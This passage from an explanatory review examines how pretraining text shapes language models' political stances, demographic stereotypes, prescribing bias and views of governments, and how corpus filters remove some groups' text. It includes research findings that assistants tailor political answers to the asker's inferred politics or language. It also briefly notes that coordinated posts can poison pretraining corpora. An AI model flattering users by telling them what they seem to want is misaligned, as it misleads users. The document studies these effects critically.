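which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n data points. With eight issues, the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. An r of 0.88 corresponds to a z of 1.38, so the 95% interval for z extends from 0.50 to 2.25. Converted back, that is 0.46 to 0.98. Asking each question thousands of times doesn't help, because the number of issues is still eight.

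The choice of issues causes a more serious problem. Four are left-wing policies and four are right-wing ones, so almost any left-leaning corpus will correlate strongly with almost any left-leaning respondent. For example, an invented respondent that fully supports the four left-wing policies and fully opposes the other four has a correlation of 0.90 with the published counts for The Pile, higher than the average for the real models. A high r therefore shows little more than that the corpus and the model both lean left.

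Nor does a close match identify which corpus a model learned from. The four pretraining collections have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, and for The Pile and RefinedWeb it is 0.997. When two corpora are that similar, a model can't match one and not the other. If r is the correlation between a model and corpus A, and s is the correlation between corpora A and B, the model's correlation with B must lie within

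r·s ± √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)]

Falcon2 has a correlation of 0.88 with RefinedWeb, so its correlation with The Pile, which it was not trained on, must be between 0.84 and 0.91.

A more informative test would compare the models on issues where their corpora differ. On open foreign policy and free-market economics, the stances in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 are roughly twice as strong as those in The Pile and RefinedWeb. If models repeat the leanings of their training data, OLMo 3 should have stronger leanings than Falcon2 and Pythia on those two issues in particular. The result would only be suggestive, because the three models also differ in size and design.

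The order of training gives better evidence of where OLMo 3's leanings began. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, but more weakly, and its stance was not statistically significant on two of the eight issues. Post-training can't have created leanings the base model already had, but it could have strengthened them, since its example answers have significantly stronger stances than the pretraining data on five issues.

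### Supreme Court cases and the Williams test

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used more specific questions. Political scientists had surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each of 32 US Supreme Court cases. One question was whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the pandemic. The Court decided that they could not, and 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats agreed.

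Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, 30 times for each case. They also searched five pretraining corpora for documents about each case, using the names of the parties and keywords such as "lethal injection", and found between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case in Dolma. They then used Llama 3 70B to grade how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. Its grades had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

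Two versions of OLMo, both pretrained on Dolma, gave answers that correlated with Dolma's leanings at 0.57 and 0.63 across 32 cases. Fisher's method gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.28 to 0.77 and 0.36 to 0.80, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is weaker than the links that Ceron and colleagues found. A correlation of 0.63 means that differences between cases in Dolma account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers.

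The match is no more specific to a model's own training corpus than before. Six of the eight models had significant correlations with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, another web collection. The six included GPT-4o, whose training text is secret, and Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B also graded the documents, so its own opinions may have improved its match.

The researchers wanted to know whether models agree more closely with their training data or with the public. Comparing two correlations by eye is risky when both involve the same model. If the model happens to give odd answers in a few cases, both correlations change together, and a test that treats them as independent gets the uncertainty wrong. The Williams test allows for this. Let the model be number 1 and the two things it might resemble be numbers 2 and 3. Then

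t = (r₁₂ − r₁₃) · √{ (n − 1)(1 + r₂₃) / [ 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (1 − r₂₃)³(r₁₂ + r₁₃)²/4 ] }

K = 1 − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃² + 2·r₁₂·r₁₃·r₂₃

where r₂₃ is the correlation between the two rivals and n is the number of cases. With 32 cases, the difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 2.05 or below −2.05.

Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic voters, but this gap does not establish that the model resembles its training data more than it resembles Democrats. If the correlation between RedPajama and the Democrats is, say, 0.4, then t is only 0.30, and the gap would have to be about 0.34 instead of 0.05 to be significant. The test is more sensitive when RedPajama and the Democrats are more alike, because most of the noise then affects both correlations equally. Even with a correlation of 0.95 between them, though, the same gap gives a t of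 about 1.0, which is not significant. Xu and colleagues also found no significant difference for this model.

T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. The Williams test showed that this correlation was significantly higher than T0's correlation with the Court, but not significantly higher than its correlations with the training corpora. For GPT-4o and the two OLMo models, the test confirmed a closer match with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the surveyed groups.

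Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. Neither result is strong evidence of how far post-training data shape a model's opinions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the example answers, and only ten had any in the preference data. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so even one as strong as the 0.57 between OLMo and Dolma would not have qualified. Ceron and colleagues avoided this problem by using eight broad issues on which many documents take a position, but as a result their correlations mostly reflect a shared left-right pattern.

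### Gender in images and captions

The largest comparison, in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, covers 400 million captioned images, which yielded about 200 million usable pictures of people. Classifiers labelled each person's apparent gender and race or ethnicity. For race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 versus 0.65).

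The researchers first looked for images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of those images with its share of all the images:

| Apparent group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
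| East Asian | −22% |

People who looked Middle Eastern were therefore about three times as common in these images as in the collection as a whole. Of the captions about them that expressed any sentiment, 40% were negative, the highest share, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women. These figures measure the words near a picture, so they don't distinguish a suspect from a police officer or a victim, and a negative caption is not necessarily hostile.

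To see whether models repeat such patterns, the researchers used 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of captioned images that showed women, counting only images that showed only women or only men. They compared this share with the gender leaning of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP's leaning for a word is its average score with pictures of women minus its average score with pictures of men, divided by the spread of the scores.

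The correlation between data and model was 0.75, 0.80 or 0.84, depending on the set of test pictures. Squaring the correlation gives R², the share of the variation that a straight line through the points explains, which was 57%, 64% or 71%. The researchers also had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion draw pictures for each word and counted the women. The line explained 63% to 64% of the variation, although those versions learned from subsets of a larger LAION collection.

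The uncertainty is small because there are more than 2,000 words. Fisher's method gives an interval of 0.83 to 0.85 for the highest correlation, assuming the words are independent. The words also differ in many ways, unlike eight policies that fall into two political blocs.

The researchers summarise this as a linear fit predicting 60–70% of gender bias. A high R² shows that the model ranks the words much as the data do. It doesn't rule out exaggeration, and the 60–70% figure doesn't mean that the data caused that share of the bias and the model added the rest. Suppose three occupations have 40%, 50% and 60% women in the training images, and 20%, 50% and 80% in the images a model generates. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 100%, yet the model has tripled the skew from 10 percentage points in each direction to 30.

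The unexplained part may also come from the data. A CLIP model trained only on LAION-400M had no information about sailors before training, so it must have learned the link between sailors and men from the images and captions. The fit measures how much of that link follows from the simplest pattern, the share of women in pictures captioned "sailor". Less direct patterns could also contribute. For example, if "sailor" often appears with "captain", and "captain" appears with men, the model may link sailors with men more strongly than the direct count would predict.

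The comparison was inconclusive for race and ethnicity. About 28% of the labelled people looked white, roughly four times as many as in the next largest group, and more than half had no clear label. Many words therefore appeared too rarely with people from other groups for a reliable count. Middle Eastern faces are strongly associated with crime words in the collection, but this study can't show whether CLIP or Stable Diffusion repeats that association.

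### Diseases and demographic groups

A leaning matters more when a model helps to make decisions, as in medicine, where researchers have examined the training text most closely. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama for 18 diseases and counted the words for racial groups within 50 words on either side. Of the racial terms they found, 46% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 38% referred to white people, who make up 58%. Some of the gap probably arises because "black" is also a colour and writers often leave "white" unstated.

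Hansen and colleagues compared these counts from RedPajama with patient descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for an earlier study. Black patients with high blood pressure were slightly overrepresented in RedPajama and greatly overrepresented in GPT-4's descriptions. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were underrepresented in RedPajama but overrepresented in the descriptions. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model might link a group to an illness through an intermediate idea, for example by connecting the group with poverty and poverty with the illness. The mismatch may also arise because RedPajama is a poor substitute for GPT-4's unpublished training data.

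In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) removed that second possibility by using Pythia and Mamba, language models pretrained only on The Pile. They counted how often 89 diseases appeared in The Pile near terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then filled in ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", and recorded the score that a model gave each completed sentence. For each disease, this produced one ranking of the groups from the text and another from the model.

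They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six groups form 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on 12 pairs and disagree on three, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Chen and colleagues report that the models' scores align with the differences in The Pile, whatever the model's size or design, and depart substantially from the real rates of disease. This directly tests the link from corpus to model. The comparison with real rates helps because, when a model and a corpus both associate a disease with a group that really has it more often, the model could have learned either a stereotype or a fact. Their agreement is stronger evidence of a learned stereotype when the corpus differs from the real rates. However, Chen and colleagues had usable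 official figures for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

Word frequency alone could produce some of the agreement. A common word such as "white" appears near many diseases, and a model tends to give common words a higher probability in any sentence. An auditor could reduce this effect by comparing each group's score for a disease with its score in a neutral sentence. Chen and colleagues also could not exclude phrases such as "white blood cells" from their counts, because the program that recognises them was too slow for a corpus this large.

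A similar link exists for medical knowledge. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models better handle clinical jargon that appears more often in major pretraining corpora. They also found documents in those corpora that support disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat.

### Opioid prescriptions

In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained their own models rather than only measuring correlations. They assembled HC4, a corpus of 89 billion tokens from medical papers, guidelines and similar sources, and cut two general web corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, to the same size. They trained small models of three designs from scratch on each corpus, nine in total.

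Their test used patients with pain from medical exam questions. For each patient, they wrote a neutral description and versions that added an ethnicity, age or gender, and asked which drug the patient received. They compared the probabilities of drug names between the versions. For each group, the score is

net bias = M_over − M_under

where M_over is the number of drugs that became significantly more likely when the description named the group, and M_under is the number that became significantly less likely. "Overprescribing" therefore means prescribing more than for the same patient with no group named, whether or not the drug is medically appropriate.

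Prescribing bias varied with the training corpus. For elderly patients, models trained on HC4 tended to underprescribe opioids, while models trained on web text tended to overprescribe pain relief. For Black patients, the HC4 models tended to overprescribe, while the web models often underprescribed. Model design also affected the results. One model trained on FineWeb, a web corpus, overprescribed opioids to every ethnic group except Asian patients, contrary to the usual pattern for web-trained models.

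Because models of the same design differed only in their training text and the vocabulary built from it, this is experimental evidence that the choice of corpus can change prescribing. There was only one model for each combination of design and corpus, so chance differences between training runs could also contribute. The score counts significant changes but ignores their size, so a small shift in ten drugs raises it more than a large shift in two.

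The experiment doesn't show that the models repeated a leaning in the text, because Maslenkova and colleagues did not measure how each corpus connects opioids with ethnicity, age or gender. The HC4 models might have underprescribed for elderly patients because medical papers warn about the dangers of opioids in old age, or for some unrelated reason. HC4 and FineWeb differ in subject, style and vocabulary as well as in what they say about patients. To isolate the effect of one leaning, researchers have to change only that part of the text.

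The researchers also suspect that larger models would be less sensitive to a patient's group. The models they tested had between 124 and 179 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models in practical use typically have billions.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

The comparisons of political stance treat a model's opinions as fixed, but its answers can change with who seems to be asking. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested six assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They used questions from American opinion surveys and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

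On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the results were:

| Introduction to the question | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| The asker is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| The asker is a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence identifying the asker as a conservative Republican lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points across the six models and moved every model to the Republican side. This shift was eight times as large as the shift for a progressive Democrat, measured by the distance between the models' answers and the survey answers. When the asker was an academic studying AI, the share changed by no more than five points.

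One explanation for the imbalance is that the models assume by default that the asker leans left. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive questions. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker gave no introduction, 87% when the asker identified as progressive, and 19% when the asker identified as conservative. The researchers note that a model's report of what it assumes may not match what produces its answers.

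They also argue that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, as expected if the models were adapting to the asker. This is weak support, because with only six models, Fisher's method gives an interval from −0.03 to 0.98 for the correlation. Part of the correlation may also be automatic, because the starting position is used to calculate the shift.

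A model may treat the introduction as an instruction. Given "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", it might write what a conservative would write, without guessing what would please the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect. Under either explanation, a model's political score depends on the introduction, so there is no single score to compare with its corpus. If the introduction exactly reversed a model's stances on the eight policy issues, a correlation of 0.88 with the training data would become −0.88, even though the data had not changed.

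This sensitivity could come from the training text. The web contains arguments by both conservatives and progressives, and a model that learned to predict both would need to infer which kind of writer produced the text. An average stance for the whole corpus hides the difference between the two groups. An auditor could instead score the documents by conservative and progressive writers separately, and compare each set with the answers a model gives when someone of the same politics asks.

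## Experiments that add slanted text to training

Maslenkova and colleagues compared corpora that differed in many ways besides slant. To test the effect of slant alone, researchers can train copies of a model on texts that differ in slant but are otherwise as similar as possible, then give every copy the same post-training and the same questions. If the answers differ, the cause must be the added text or chance variation between training runs.

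A correlation can't rule out other causes the way an experiment can. Falcon2 leans the same way as RefinedWeb, but Falcon2's developers made many other choices that could have contributed to its lean.

Ideally, researchers would train two large models from scratch on corpora that differ only in the slanted text. That is usually too expensive, so they use continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on word prediction using added text. This can exaggerate the effect, because the slanted text comes last, when it has the most influence, and no other text dilutes it. It can also understate the effect, because the amount of text is small and the model already has leanings from its first training. Continued pretraining can therefore show which way a kind of text pushes a model, but the size of the push may be quite different in ordinary training. It also doesn't show that removing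 such text from a corpus would have the opposite effect.

### Partisan news and Reddit

In an early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. The researchers first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, to avoid creating hateful models.

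They scored the models with the political compass test, which has 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). The largest shift they highlight came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news corpora by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

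Feng and colleagues then trained four of the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. On hate speech against Black people, the two left-leaning versions scored 89.9 and 89.8 out of 100, and the two right-leaning versions scored 88.8 and 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning versions did slightly better (86.4 and 86.9, against 86.2 and 85.1). The researchers report the same pattern for hate speech against men, although the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored lowest of the four in that category. In a similar misinformation test, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning media and more lenient with left-leaning media, while right-leaning versions did the reverse.

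The added text caused these differences, but it isn't clear which feature of the text was responsible, because left-leaning and right-leaning forums also differ in subject and style.

### Chinese state media in a web corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used a better-matched comparison. They asked whether governments that control the press at home also influence American chatbots through the chatbots' training text, with China as the main case.

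They began with two collections that they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, according to earlier work by some of the same researchers. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". They then searched for the same phrasing in the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX.

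Their program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compares two documents using cosine similarity. If no sequence repeats within a document, this is

similarity = (sequences in both documents) / √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second)

Two documents match if their similarity is at least 0.2. For example, a web page with 900 sequences and an article with 400 match if they share at least 120, because √(900 × 400) is 600 and 120/600 is 0.2. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of them and the other in 94.8%.

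About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, but was close to the overall rate for documents about soccer or the weather. The highest rate was for plenary sessions of the Party's Central Committee. That search required three formal terms, and a page that uses all three is likely to quote official language, so the rate partly reflects the choice of keywords.

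Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. However, they counted the 1.64% by copied phrases and the Wikipedia documents by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's phrases in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes the ratio about 12.

Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching documents share only some passages with a state article, so official wording seems to spread well beyond official sites. A developer who blocked those sites would miss most of that wording.

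### Signs of the same text in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 such phrases, each 20 words long, and compared its continuations with the real ones. They counted a phrase as memorised if the edit distance between the two continuations, divided by the length of the longer one, was below 0.4. Edit distance is the number of characters you have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

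By this measure, the GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. That was at least as high as the rate for phrases typical of the rest of CulturaX.

Many state phrases are slogans, which a model could also have learned from foreign newspapers or critics quoting them. The researchers therefore also tested the models with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too. This is good evidence that the companies trained the models on some state-coordinated text, but it can't show how much they used or whether it affected the models' opinions.

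### Training on scripted news

To test the effect on opinions, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining separately on three Chinese corpora:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random documents from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing any that resembled the state-coordinated articles

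The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy and the original model the same short post-training in English. Then they asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the newly trained model's answer about 50% of the time.

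After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80%. With 144 independent questions, the margin of error would be 6 or 7 points. The true margin is probably wider, because many of the questions differ only in the leader or institution they name. All three corpora made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After the full 64,000 examples, the models gave these answers to two of the questions:

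| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are its local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Random web text | Yes | Yes, under a "multi-party system" |
| Unscripted state news | No, it is a hybrid | Yes, but with some problems |
| Scripted state news | No, it is a democracy | Yes |

The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were. A model that added one polite sentence to every answer could score as high as one that denied every criticism. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

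The unscripted news is the most useful comparison because both news corpora taught the model more Chinese, exposed it to newspaper style, and covered similar subjects in the same years. These shared features can't easily explain why scripted news had a stronger effect, so the government's own wording or framing probably contributed. The match is imperfect because topics such as "local politics" are broad, and scripted articles might mention national leaders more often within them. The comparison also leaves out part of the government's influence, because the state controls the unscripted newspapers too.

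Random web text also made the model more favourable, possibly because people writing in Chinese tend to describe China more positively than people writing in English, even without instructions to do so. Censorship could have a similar effect by removing critical pages before anyone can collect them. The researchers also removed only documents that resembled their two collections, so other state-influenced text probably remained. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that the 80% should not all be attributed to scripts.

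Training on scripted news had the strongest effect when the questions were in Chinese. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, probably because those languages share some written characters or tokens with Chinese. Answers in English shifted less.

The main conclusions held when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, so they are unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. The effect weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so later training can offset at least some of it. They acknowledge that they trained Llama on the state articles last, whereas a commercial model is trained on them mixed in with other text, and that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

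### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state media mainly affects answers in Chinese, commercial models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions in both languages and translating the answers so that judges could compare them without knowing the original language. In a test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for other questions.

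Language models judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. These estimates hardly changed when the researchers applied design-based supervised learning, the correction that Egami and colleagues developed. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

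These comparisons are correlational because nobody varied the training data. Chinese state media could have caused the gap, but so could Chinese writing in general. A model might also infer from the language that the user is Chinese and adapt its answer, much as the assistants that Törnberg and Schimmel tested adapted theirs to a conservative user. That tendency could itself come from training text, but not necessarily from propaganda.

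A language gap is also a poor measure of a model's overall slant. In *Model Audit*, an online update with newer models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro has a gap of only 59%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. The gap is small because its English answers are already strongly favourable to China. In direct comparisons between models, it was the most favourable to China in both languages.

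### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 37 countries other than China. They chose countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, because one government's media could plausibly dominate the political text in such a language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language.

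The less press freedom a country had, the more likely an answer in its own language was to be more favourable than one in English. For the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little or the English one was more favourable. The researchers later reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern across 38 countries.

To check whether some languages lead a model to say nicer things about every government, the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China. They generally found no such link with press freedom. They got similar results with other measures of press freedom and, for most models, with Spanish or Chinese in place of English.

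The correlation may still have several causes. Independent newspapers criticise their own governments, so part of the pattern could come from critical text in free countries rather than flattering text in unfree ones. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth, nationalism and how much their people publish online. A sample of 37 countries is too small to separate all these factors.

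Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive by itself, but they argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all the results. Their conclusion about the direction of the effect is reasonable, because the Llama experiment shows that state media text can have this effect and the memorisation test suggests that commercial models were trained on such text. The size of the effect in commercial models is unknown. To measure how much of GPT-4o's 84% comes from state media, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without that text.

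### How common state media is in other languages

The researchers expect the influence to be strongest where a government publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) provided data on where this might happen. They searched two large web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or about 58 million after removing duplicates.

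Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they also recorded whether the state controls each outlet's editorial decisions:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
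| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Controlled outlets therefore supply about 10% of all the Uyghur pages. Russian and Chinese also have many state media pages, but they have so much other text that the shares are only 1.0% and 0.2%. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, but the two studies used different corpora and methods. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, which leaves out official wording that other sites have copied. Their shares may understate how much state-written text a model is trained on, especially for countries where such copying is common.

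In English, state media made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each web crawl. The share of those state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year. This affects the figures because outlets run by the US government, such as Voice of America, had only recently moved into the controlled category. With 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

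The last part of that rise came mainly from a drop in pages from independent outlets. From late 2024, many of them blocked web crawlers, and their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed much less. A corpus can therefore become more dependent on government-controlled news even if governments publish no more than before. People can also try to influence training data deliberately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by Graf and colleagues, finds that coordinated posts on public websites can reach pretraining corpora.

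## Whose text the filters remove

An audit of a finished corpus covers only the text that the developers kept, and they usually discard most of the web text they start with. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google started with 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text when it built C4 and kept 156 billion, or about 11%. Some of C4's rules remove fragments and placeholder text. Developers also filter out offensive or poorly written pages, which can remove more text about one group than about another.

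### How filters decide

Consider a harmless sentence that might appear on a clinic's website:

"We offer free sex education to gay and lesbian teenagers."

C4's developers deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. "Sex" is on the list, so this filter would remove a clinic's whole page for using the word, including its opening hours and its advice on asthma. The people who compiled the list wanted to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete, where blocking a harmless word does little damage.

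A toxicity classifier takes the rest of the sentence into account. It learns from examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless, then gives each new text a probability of being toxic. The developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. If the classifier gives the clinic's sentence a probability of 0.45, the developer removes it at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.8. A harmless sentence can score this high if most of the training examples that mention "gay" or "lesbian" are abusive, because the classifier then treats the words themselves as signs of abuse.

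A quality classifier doesn't look for harm at all. Its developers choose a collection that they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and train the classifier to tell it apart from random web pages. A common design adds up a weight for each word on the page and converts the total, s, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Words typical of the preferred collection have positive weights, and words typical of random pages have negative ones. If the clinic's page has many phrases such as "book now" and "call us", its total might be −1.5, which gives a score of 0.18. According to *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), RedPajama's developers used a cut-off of 0.25 for a classifier of this kind, which would exclude the clinic's page. If a newspaper article quoted the same sentence and had a total of 1, the article would score 0.73 and the sentence would stay in the corpus.

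### What C4's blocklist deleted

C4's blocklist removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the other filters, but those pages contained 21% of the text. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages it kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist probably removed many essays and court judgments along with the pornography.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 31% of the pages were in groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms the researchers searched for, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. They read a small sample and found that 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, and several were about same-sex relationships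 or marriage. Most of the pages in that sample were the kind the list was meant to remove, but removing the harmless ones takes away text from which a model could learn that "gay" is an ordinary word.

### Quality as a matter of topic

Lucy and colleagues studied whose websites the filters remove. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, used that page to identify the owner's interests, occupation and country, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. For most of the filters, they simulated deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, it would delete about 10% of the pages in every occupation.

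A classifier modelled on the one used for GPT-3, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users link to, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. A classifier trained to favour only Wikipedia removed 21% of wedding planners' pages and 20% of those whose owners called themselves "momma". When the researchers instead kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, the Wikipedia classifier kept 33% of sopranos' pages, and one based on Reddit links kept 43% of game developers'. These classifiers seem to score pages on their subject at least as much as on the quality of their writing.

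Developers of English corpora use language filters to discard pages in other languages. One such filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to delete a page from an East Asian site as one from a Northern European site, even though all of these pages had already passed another test for English. Some contained foreign names that the filter misclassified as another language, and others gave the same text in two languages. Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

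Some results didn't fit the expectation that filters favour the powerful. The filters kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, and a country's filter scores had no significant link with its national income. Lucy and colleagues didn't examine race or gender, because few site owners state them.

### Named women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at the people a text mentions instead of the people who wrote it. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets to learn how developers filter harmful text from pretraining data. The reports describe eight approaches, from blocklists to human review, but disclosure has worsened over time. The reports they read on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 don't mention any such filtering. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions heuristics and classifiers but doesn't specify which ones.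 Dolma's developers were unusual in testing their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

They then applied seven filters to their samples of Common Crawl, in which they had linked people's names to Wikidata entries. The filters removed these shares of the mentions:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
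| Hatebase (list of hate terms) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, based on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters leave vulnerable groups less well represented. Most of the harm filters do lower women's share of mentions, but only slightly. C4's blocklist, for example, reduces it from 21.5% to 21.2%. Contrary to the conclusion, the same list slightly raises the share of people from post-colonial backgrounds, from 16.1% to 16.2%. The quality filters remove far more text and raise women's share, which reaches 24.7% with the filter based on Reddit links.

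The real losses from a blocklist are probably larger than these, because the experiment removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers deleted whole pages. Among the removed mentions of Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would consider many of these removals correct, and Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that they aren't necessarily harmful. Hatebase is harder to defend, because its most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", so it could remove a wedding announcement.

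The choice of filter also determines which kinds of harmful text are removed. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Quality filters could not replace these harm filters. The one based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those the harm filters had flagged, so sentences flagged as harmful were more likely than average to remain.

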